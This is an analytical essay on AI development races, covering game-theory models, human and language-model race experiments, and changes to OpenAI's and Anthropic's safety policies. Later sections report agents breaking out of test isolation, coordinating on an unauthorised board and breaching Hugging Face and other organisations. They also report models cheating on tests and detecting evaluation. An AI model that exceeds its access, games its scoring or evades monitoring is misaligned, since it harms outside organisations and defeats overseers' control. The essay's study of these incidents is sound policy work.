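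Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but they make it safer only when the number of companies is below the critical size. Above that size, they make it more dangerous, plausibly because each company has less to lose. When there are few companies, each expects to gain from the end of the race. Extra money brings that gain nearer, so a company has more reason to protect it by spending on safety. In a crowded race, each company expects a loss, and bringing that loss nearer leaves it with less to protect and more reason to put winning ahead of safety.

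In a small market, limits on computing power, a common proposal for slowing AI, would therefore delay AGI but could make it less safe when it arrives. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities.

In an earlier model, from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), cheaper computing power lowers safety if safety becomes sufficiently harder to achieve as systems become more capable. But a large enough subsidy to a single developer can produce very high safety, because that developer can take precautions and still win comfortably. A large Δ has the same effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Such a subsidy also leaves one organisation in charge, and nothing in the calculation ensures that it uses its position well.

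If spreading AI development more widely meant replacing one frontier developer with five independent groups, all trying to win the race, both models would predict more danger in most conditions, regardless of who owned the groups. A community-run laboratory trying to win would count as another competitor, but people who only use, study or adapt a finished AI model would not, because they aren't racing.

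### A cautious competitor

A company can sometimes make the race safer by committing to move slowly. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals respond to a believable commitment by slowing down too, and all of them can end up better off. Dario Amodei's promise on Anthropic's listing day not to bend to business pressure would work this way only if OpenAI and Google believed Anthropic would keep it even when it was behind.

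A public developer can have a similar effect. According to a UChicago Harris article on the result, a government-sponsored project that put safety before speed would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private companies to be more careful. The article also reports that Switzerland is pursuing a similar model.

The paper claims only that cautious public entry can improve welfare "in some environments". The public project would add a competitor, so the benefit of its caution has to outweigh the harm from the extra competition. Private companies would also have little reason to adjust to a project with no chance of winning, so a government would need to fund one near the frontier and then resist rushing it. Public ownership alone doesn't guarantee that restraint, since governments also want to win races.

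### Launching too soon, or waiting for somebody else

The models so far are about building AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) instead models two companies deciding when to launch products that are ready to sell but may be unsafe. Each company can launch now or spend a period testing first. A launch reveals for certain whether a product is safe, and the company can withdraw it if it isn't. Testing never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one. If one company launches a safe product first and the other enters later, the first company keeps more than half of the market.

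Suppose a safe product earns a profit of 1 per period, an unsafe one costs its maker 1 in liability, and each product has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. Launching in the first period then has an expected loss of 0.10 (0.45 − 0.55). If testing is perfect, the companies also learn nothing from an early launch that they couldn't have learned by testing. Two companies that wanted to maximise their combined profit would wait.

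Competition changes this through the market share that goes to the first mover. Assume that the two products have the same flaws, so that either both are safe or neither is. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the first mover keeps 80 percent of the market, its expected advantage is 0.45 × (0.80 − 0.50), or 0.135. That exceeds the loss of 0.10, so each company launches early whatever the other does.
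- If it keeps 70 percent, the advantage is 0.09. A company launching alone would lose more than it gained, but two companies launching together share the first-period loss, at 0.05 each. Each launches if it expects the other to.
- If it keeps 60 percent, the advantage is only 0.045, and both companies wait.

In the middle case, the companies race because they fear missing out. Both would earn more if both waited, and neither would have a reason to launch early if it trusted the other to wait, so reassurance could prevent the race. It couldn't in the 80 percent case, because each company does better by launching whether or not its rival waits, even though both would prefer that neither raced. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma.

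*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma that arguments for racing often take for granted. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters assume. Even a modest reduction in those benefits can matter. In Choi and colleagues' example, lowering the first mover's share by ten percentage points is enough for reassurance to stop a race that it otherwise couldn't.

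Companies are more likely to launch early when their products use similar technology. If the two products' flaws were independent, both would be safe only about 20 percent of the time, and the company that launched first would less often face a safe rival. Its advantage at an 80 percent market share would fall from 0.135 to about 0.06. Many AI products use the same few underlying models, so shared flaws are a realistic assumption.

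Competition can also have the opposite effect and make companies delay a launch. Suppose that two companies' products share the same flaws, each product has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market, and testing catches 80 percent of unsafe products. If both companies launch early, each can expect to earn 0.10 over the two periods. If both test first, each can expect 0.092. But if one waits while the other launches, the one that waits can expect 0.16, because the launch shows it whether its own product is safe, and the one that launches can expect only 0.04. So both wait, each hoping the other will launch first, and both earn slightly less than if they had launched early.

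That hurts the companies' combined profits but may be good for everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that when a catastrophe would greatly harm society, no company should launch in the first period unless later benefits count for much more than present ones. In their model, a company can also withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage. Learning by launching would be a much worse idea if a disaster could not be reversed.

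Choi and colleagues also find that racing to launch can be a bigger problem at moderate risk than at high risk. When profit and liability are equal and both periods are weighted equally, moderate risk can produce a race, while higher risk can make companies wait too long. If the chance of an unsafe product is above about 73 percent, neither company launches early, with or without competition. Companies avoid risks that are clearly bad for their own finances, but racing becomes a problem when the risk is low enough, or the liability light enough, for a head start to outweigh it.

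### Whether safety costs speed

In all these models, safety uses up time or resources. That fairly describes much safety work, but not work on reliability and security, because business customers pay for these and so bring in money for more research.

Suppose we change Armstrong and colleagues' model slightly, so that a team loses only half a unit of speed for each unit of safety because customers' payments make up for the rest. A team trying to overtake the leader then gains only half as much speed from each precaution it drops. With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.05, the winner's safety doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. If each unit of safety reduced speed by only a tenth of a unit, the winner could be completely safe.

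The danger comes from neglecting safety work that customers don't pay for, such as precautions against attacks on other people or against a future system escaping control. A company could keep making its products more reliable for customers while neglecting this work.

### How much the winner takes

High enmity and a large first-mover advantage both depend on losing being very harmful to a developer. The evidence for this is mixed. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes fierce competition among the leading AI companies but also large economies of scale, which could concentrate the market later. So far, several companies have earned large revenues at the same time, and being overtaken for a few weeks has not ruined any of them.

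That could change. Choi and colleagues list several ways in which an early lead can grow. Users supply data that improve the product, which attracts more users. A personal AI agent that has learned someone's habits is hard to replace. And a company with a better model can use it to write software and build the next model faster. This last effect would bring AI development closest to a race with one winner. It is not yet clear whether any company could keep such a lead, but developers will race if they believe a lasting lead is possible, even if they turn out to be wrong.

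If a larger prize makes the race more dangerous, sharing the prize should make it safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model with a promise that the winner will give part of any enormous profit to good causes. This narrows the gap between winning and losing, because the winner keeps less for itself and the losers care somewhat about those causes.

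For example, if every developer promises to donate half the prize and regards the donations as 20 percent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.5 has the same effect as an enmity of 0.28. With a gap of 0.05, the winner's safety then rises from 0.10 to 0.18. Promising the whole prize brings complete safety. In one typical two-company race, companies would gain even from promising the whole prize, as long as they thought the donations no more than 40 percent as bad as a disaster. They would lose the profit but avoid a race they would probably have regretted.

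Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme could fail because a company that won such a race might be powerful enough to break its promise. Competitors may also want more than money. A founder who wants to be first, or a government that wants military superiority, still has that motive when the winner donates its profits.

The models of a race to AGI also assume that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If a slower developer can also release a dangerous system, its precautions matter too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's effect on safety grows relative to the winner's. Safety then resembles a shared good, because everyone benefits from one developer's caution and each developer is tempted to leave the effort to others.

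### When the developer that causes the harm pays for it

A catastrophe that hurts everybody equally does surprisingly little to discourage a race. In the example with five companies, doubling the harm a catastrophe does, from 60 to 120, lowers the expected result of racing from minus 12 to minus 36. It also lowers the expected result of quitting from minus 24 to minus 48, so racing is still better by 12.

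Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same cancellation in a model where rivals choose when to deploy AGI. In the model, the size of the catastrophe does not affect when they deploy. Standard investment theory predicts delay when so much is uncertain, but Tan points out that the United States and China are accelerating investment while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe.

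The cancellation requires a rival's system to be about as dangerous as the developer's own. It weakens if the developer can make its system clearly safer than the one that would otherwise win, or if the developer that causes the harm loses more than everyone else, for example by paying damages or losing customers.

Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include such a penalty, but it is easy to add one. Let the team that causes a disaster lose an extra amount, p, measured against a prize of 1. The second team now has to weigh that penalty before cutting its safety to overtake, so the leader can be more careful. The winner's safety becomes

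s = (p + Δ(1 + p)) / (p + e), up to a maximum of 1.

With no penalty this is the original Δ/e. In the dangerous case, with an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.05, a penalty worth half the prize raises the winner's safety from 0.10 to about 0.58. Even if the gap shrinks to nothing, safety stays at 0.50, whereas in the original model it would fall to zero. So the finding that a very close race destroys caution holds only while a disaster hurts the developer responsible no more than it hurts its rivals. Even with the penalty, the dangerous case still carries a terrible 42 percent chance of disaster.

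Choi and colleagues' example shifts in the same direction when liability rises. With a liability of 1 and the first mover keeping 80 percent of the market, both companies launch early. Raising the liability to 1.5 brings the expected first-period loss to 0.375, which is more than the advantage of 0.135, so both wait.

They also calculate that a company without rivals should be liable for the total harm to society divided by 1 + C, where C is the benefit to consumers for each unit of the company's profit. If a disaster does harm of 10 and consumers gain as much as the company does, the right liability is 5. Making the company pay the full 10 would discourage it too much, because it would bear all the harm but receive only half the benefit.

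If liability were only 2 in that example, even a monopolist deciding on a single launch would take too much risk. It would launch whenever the chance of an unsafe product was below 33 percent, but launching makes sense for society only when that chance is below 17 percent. Raising liability to 5 would lower the monopolist's limit to 17 percent.

When two companies compete, even correctly set liability may not prevent an early launch, because each still hopes to take market share from the other. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest reducing first-mover advantages and making the companies' technology less alike. Since governments have few good ways to do either, Choi and colleagues also see a case for direct regulation before release, similar to the EU's AI Act.

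A developer also can't pay a penalty larger than its wealth. If the prize is worth ten times that wealth, the penalty in the adjusted formula can't exceed 0.1, and the winner's safety in the close race reaches only 0.26. If the disaster leaves no courts to order payment, the penalty is zero and safety falls back to 0.10.

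## Repeated races tested with people and AI models

Real developers compete for years and can respond to what their rivals do, which models of a single contest leave out. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. Researchers have since tested versions of it with paid volunteers and with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

### A race in many rounds

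In each round, a company develops its technology either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs extra and moves the company forward one step, while unsafe work avoids that cost and moves it s steps, where s is greater than 1. If s is 1.5, a race that takes 100 rounds of safe work takes about 67 rounds of unsafe work. The companies share a small income each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. If they finish together, they split it.

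The drawback of unsafe work is the risk of a private setback, in which a company loses everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is p for a company that always works unsafely and p/2 for one that does so half the time.

Han and colleagues simulate 100 companies that race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than calculating their best strategy. Some always play safe, some always play unsafe, and others start safe and then repeat whatever their rival did in the previous round.

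Suppose that the prize is 100, that it dwarfs the income from each round, and that s is 1.5. In the time a safe race takes, two safe companies earn 50 each. Two unsafe companies also split the prize, but they finish sooner and can start on the next one, so in the same time each earns 75 multiplied by its chance of avoiding a setback, 1 − p. Both are better off playing safe when

p > 1 − 1/s, which is about 0.33 here.

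But an unsafe company that meets a safe one takes the whole prize at the faster pace, earning 150 × (1 − p), while the safe company gets almost nothing. If a company is equally likely to meet either kind of rival, playing safe earns it more only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s), which is about 0.78.

The two thresholds create three regions. The table works through one risk level in each.

| Setback risk, p | Two safe companies earn | Two unsafe companies earn | Unsafe company earns against a safe one | Better for both | What spreads |
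|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 each | 60 each | 120 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 60% | 50 each | 30 each | 60 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 90% | 50 each | 7.5 each | 15 | Safe | Safe |

Above 78 percent, companies learn to play safe without any rule, because they lose too much from setbacks. Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe play spreads even though the companies would earn more if they all played safe, so a rule that enforced safety would help them. In the upper part of this range, above about 67 percent, a company that trusts its rival to play safe does best by playing safe too. Below that, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company does best by playing unsafe even if it trusts its rival to play safe.

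Restricting speed would be a mistake in this model when the risk is below 33 percent, because the companies reach the prize sooner by moving fast and setbacks are too rare to cancel the gain. At a risk of 20 percent, enforced caution would cut each company's earnings from 60 to 50.

However, this counts only what the companies earn. Han and colleagues find the thresholds stay the same when the racers share the damage from a setback, but they don't include harm to anyone outside the race. At a risk of 20 percent, the advantage of speed would disappear if each setback also did outsiders harm worth a third of the prize. The model therefore supports leaving fast developers alone only where the risk is low and they bear most of the damage.

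Copying a rival's last move, which often sustains cooperation in other repeated games, helps little when the prize is near. By the time a careful company responds to an unsafe move, it is already half a step behind, and matching its rival's speed from then on won't close the gap. More competitors raise the chance that at least one plays unsafe and wins, so unsafe play spreads even at risks that would keep two companies careful.

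A distant prize changes the result, because the income from each round then matters more than finishing first. Safe play spreads much more easily, and companies can become more cautious than is good for their own earnings. Their behaviour depends mainly on the chance of being caught working unsafely and losing that round's income, rather than on speed. A regulator using this model would therefore need to know how close the companies think the prize is.

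### Playing the race for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of strangers play a version of this race online, with each player acting as a technology company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also earned more money. Players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

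The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer the setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. This private risk was highest for a player who had made only unsafe moves, at 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game, and was proportionally lower for a player who had made fewer unsafe moves.

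At a maximum risk of 60 percent, two players who always chose safe could expect 59 units each, while two who always chose unsafe could expect only 27 each. But a player who always chose safe against a rival who always chose unsafe could expect about 5. A player could also exploit an always-safe rival by making one unsafe move, then playing safe from then on and winning by half a step. In a nine-round race, even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that one move carried a setback risk of only 10 percent.

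Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, publishing them before they collected the data. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict how often they played unsafe. Neither prediction held. In the regressions, which cover 2,888 choices by 338 participants from the second round onwards, people played unsafe 56 percent of the time at both risk levels. Their choices between gambles did not usefully predict how often they played unsafe.

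The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. In that version, participants played unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference between the versions is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the regressions. The versions also ran on different dates, and about 69 percent of the people in the 10 percent version were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version.

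After finding no support for either prediction, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns in how the races unfolded. This exploratory analysis can suggest a good hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction because anyone who searches enough data will find some patterns by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players followed their rivals. In the fullest regression, if a player had just played safe, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds of switching to unsafe by about 83 percent. That would raise a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe to about 65 percent. In the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds rise by only about 33 percent, and the result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between generally careful pairs and generally reckless ones.

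The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is much weaker, although that claim comes first in the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, being one more step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about 34 percent, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant (p = 0.11) when the regression leaves out each player's opening move. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern disappears or reverses slightly. In a simpler regression that pools all these situations, players in front were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe.

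Together, these factors explain only a little of the variation between choices. The analysis also can't separate cause from coincidence, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race, not just the previous round.

A larger gap in the design is that every participant had a rival, so the experiment can show how people behave in a race but not that the race made them less safe. Unsafe moves earned more in each round whatever the other player did, and some people might have chosen them just as often without a rival. A version in which people developed the technology alone, with the same payments and risks, would show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

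### Small stakes and private risks

Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of up to £5. People might be more careful if a company's survival were at stake, or less careful if they could win a fortune. Participants also played alone and anonymously, while a company has customers, regulators, a reputation, and staff who can object to a decision or resign over it.

Because the setback was private, losing players kept their small earnings however recklessly they had behaved. When the risk was high enough, it could therefore be safer to finish second on purpose. Finishing second would offer no protection from an AI catastrophe that reached everyone. Players also could not harm bystanders or even the other player's technology, so the experiment did not test whether people hold back to protect others.

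Fernández Domingos and Han can reproduce the general pattern of their results with an evolutionary model that adds a fourth strategy, which opens with an unsafe move and then copies the rival. But the model fits best when players pay almost no attention to who is earning more and change strategy at random fairly often. When players imitate higher earners more strongly, the model predicts almost no unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90 percent, where real people still chose it more than half the time. The theory is useful for working out which choices the incentives favor, but so far it is poor at predicting how people respond to them.

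### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the two-player game, with each model racing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, came closest to the human average of 56 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

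The table shows the percentage of unsafe play at each maximum risk, rounded to the nearest percent, for the five AI models with published figures. It also includes the human results (without the opening round) and the prediction from the evolutionary model with stronger imitation.

| Who played | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
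| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 played unsafe on nearly every move at low risk and on almost none at high risk, so its average of 33 percent doesn't describe its play in either case. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds into eleven common patterns of play. The human participants showed all eleven, but every Claude Opus 5 race fit one of two.

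Instructions strongly affected how the models played. They described the company's executive in one of six ways, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-taking one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played. A language model's behaviour in this game therefore reveals little about any fixed preference for safety, since a sentence in the instructions can replace that preference.

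It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that isn't one of the seven. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected earnings 17 percent of the time. Its choices also depended on irrelevant details. Retelling the game as a different story could change how it played when the letter P stood for a safe move, but not when Q did.

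Two OpenAI models also raced in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Neither model's rate of unsafe play rose steadily with group size, contrary to what a simple reading of the race models would suggest. But the payments for each round also changed with group size, and each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races, so this is weak evidence either way.

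### Races with governments and negotiation

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise that gives players many more options than safe and unsafe. In the 2019 version, two teams play governments and two play technology companies, such as Google or China's Baidu. Each turn, every team commits to up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among possible technologies without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then works out the results of all the choices at once and tracks each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power.

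*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects lessons from almost 200 hours of play across 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world, and companies' interests often clashed with those of their governments. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change a game's course. Players repeatedly reached international agreements on AI, which then came under strain.

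These lessons come from a specialist's structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators. The designers also built the race into the game, partly to make players more aware of catastrophic risks from AI. Intelligence Rising therefore can't show how likely real companies are to race, and players who came away worried about racing may only have learned what the designers set out to teach.

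Intelligence Rising is better suited to finding problems that a simpler game rules out. The volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could watch their rivals but could not make agreements with them, so we can't tell from their unsafe play what they would have done if they could. Players of Intelligence Rising could make agreements and often did, but had difficulty keeping them.

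## What AI companies have done under competition

Frontier developers' actions since 2025 show how they behave when far more is at stake than in the race experiments. But nobody knows what OpenAI or Anthropic would have done without rivals, and a change made during a race may have another cause. The best available evidence that competition caused a change is a company naming its rivals in its own policy. An employee's account of the company's motives is weaker evidence, and timing alone is weaker still, because some rival is nearly always about to launch something.

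### Time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests on new models from months to days. Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), attributes this to eight people familiar with the matter and adds that the tests had become less thorough. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Some researchers inside OpenAI said the company no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as models helping people make biological weapons.

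OpenAI answered that it still put safety first, using automated tools and tests on near-final models. Four days after the report, it published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which added that the company needed tests that could keep up because it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

Part of the fall in testing time could come from the faster release schedule. If a team spends six months of every year testing and the company goes from one release a year to six, each release gets one month of testing instead of six, though the total is unchanged. That would still leave the further drop to less than a week unexplained. Automation, smaller differences between one model and the next, or less careful work could account for the rest. The number of days spent testing doesn't show how much each of these contributed, since a large set of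 automated tests may run overnight.

The faster schedule may be a response to rivals. City AM describes OpenAI as racing to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, and quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying of the companies, "they're all in a rush". This is informed opinion about motives. Settling the matter would take evidence such as an internal memo showing that OpenAI shortened a test to beat a rival's launch.

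Testers outside the companies described similar pressure in July 2026, when some told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach the limit on requests, so they can't run a large study in that time.

Several of their other difficulties would remain if every company slowed down. Good tests have become expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that a harder hacking test would require his staff to buy unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Models also cheat on tests more often and increasingly recognise when they are being tested, according to Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR. An extra month of testing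 helps little if a model behaves well only because it has detected the test.

Chan says the deadlines are short and access is limited because companies let testers in voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". A tester who demands three more weeks may not be invited back. Competition gives companies a reason to rush testing, but they can do so only because no rule guarantees testers enough time.

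OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners, at the US government's request, to give time for assessments of what the model could do. It launched the model publicly on 9 July 2026. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) compares this with an earlier government order to Anthropic to restrict two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both companies were still at the frontier months later, so a short delay was evidently not fatal, at least when the government imposed it on both.

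### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It applies to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

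Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements in an area if another frontier developer releases a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

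OpenAI's reasoning is based on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. By this reasoning, a criminal who can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model gains little if ChatGPT offers the same help, so blocking such requests in ChatGPT annoys legitimate users and protects hardly anyone.

The argument is much weaker for loss of control. If two companies each run a badly monitored system with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster on its own, the chance of at least one disaster is about 2 percent. The rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's system safer. Yet the clause covers all three areas, including AI self-improvement, where loss of control is the main worry.

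The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also allows large cuts in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of harmful requests and a rival's stop 60 percent. That requirement alone would let OpenAI drop to 61 percent, and if a third company then released an equally capable model that stopped 30 percent, OpenAI could drop to 31. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

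OpenAI's policy makes the link to competitors explicit. The clause permits OpenAI to lower safeguards, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has lowered any.

Other parts of the revision have little visible connection with rivals. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of both the clause and OpenAI's decision to make testing for disinformation voluntary. OpenAI said it made testing voluntary because persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, and it moved the subject to its other policies. The revision also gave AI self-improvement its own category and required a written report on whether each set of safeguards works. A group of internal safety leaders reviews these reports, but OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice.

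### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to apply a matching set of safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic backed this requirement with a commitment to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

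Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the latter on its own. According to Semafor, one board member wrote that the company preferred flexibility to binding itself in advance.

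Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in an interview quoted by PC Gamer that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost cites another company statement blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

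This is the strongest evidence in the record that competition weakened a safety commitment, but it concerns a race that Anthropic expected. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes, in which a cautious developer pauses while careless ones move ahead, "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the change that have less to do with rivals. It said that it was hard to tell when a model had reached a given level of dangerous capability. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. The federal government had also moved more slowly on safety than Anthropic had hoped.

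Some of the safeguards that Anthropic had planned for future models might also be impossible for any company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND describes a security standard that would protect a model's weights from the world's best state hackers, and judges it "currently not possible". A company with no competitors would have the same difficulty.

Anthropic's explanation deserves some suspicion too, because blaming rivals is more comfortable than admitting that a promise had become too burdensome. The two reasons are difficult for outsiders to tell apart, since a promise to pause becomes a burden largely because rivals would use the pause to get ahead.

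Some promises in the new policy depend on what competitors do. The first two in the table concern models that could dramatically speed up AI research, for example by making two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate in one year. The last row follows from what the policy leaves out.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly has a significant lead | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
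| Every competitor at the same level has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Rivals are close, and at least one is careless | No specific commitment to delay |

The first row closely resembles the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. The best AI models changed places within weeks during 2026, so Anthropic could rarely have shown "clear evidence" of a significant lead. The pledge therefore gives the least protection in a close race, which those race models treat as the most dangerous kind. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and kept the appendix on competitors.

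Anthropic also assumes that rivals would continue if it paused. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a believable commitment to go slowly leads rivals to slow down too. Anthropic's new pledge has so many conditions that it is less likely to have that effect, so dropping the old one removed a possible influence on rivals as well as a limit on Anthropic.

An earlier change to the policy shows why timing alone is poor evidence. In May 2025, the same month it activated a stricter set of safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the matching security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. This made the standard easier to meet just when the company had to meet it. But Anthropic's stated reason was that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger from biological weapons came mainly from large numbers of outsiders getting past the safeguards. That argument doesn't depend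 on competition and may well be right.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or abandoned pledges to stop on their own if their models approach dangerous limits. Some of the four now make stopping depend on what competitors do.

### Models under test that entered real systems

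Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the models' hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, were probably responsible.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

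Several things went wrong, and each can be explained without a race between companies. The isolation failed, and so did the monitoring, since OpenAI took a week from the end of the attack to connect it with its own agents. The agents' focus on the scoring also reflects a weakness of current methods, since training for a high score can produce behaviour that nobody wanted, as it did with GPT-4o. Chan told Axios that earlier testing, better isolation and closer monitoring would all help, but that a secure box is hard to build for something much smarter than its builders.

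Haste could still have contributed, because isolation and monitoring take staff time that a company in a hurry might use elsewhere. Showing that it did would require evidence that OpenAI turned down stronger precautions to release a model sooner. A longer test would not have fixed the problem, because the breach happened during a test, and more days would have given badly contained agents more time to do damage. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argues that testing models just before release is no longer enough, because a capable model can already do harm in training or in the company's own tests.

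Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that two Claude models and an unnamed internal one had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Malicious software that one of the models had published online ran on 15 systems. In this case, the cause was that people had set up the tests incorrectly.

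Two leading rivals made the same kind of mistake within months of each other, which fits recent improvements in AI models at least as well as it fits a shared pressure to hurry. Models had only recently become good enough at hacking to break into real organisations, so a badly built test that would have been harmless a year or two earlier now harmed them. Both companies later paused some of their work, which a company that cared only about speed would have been slower to do.

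### Signs of more safety work

Safety practices have also spread from one competitor to another. Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic calls this spread a "race to the top" and says the policies helped shape those laws, though this is its own assessment of its influence. A company can't gain an advantage by dropping a practice that the law also requires of its rivals.

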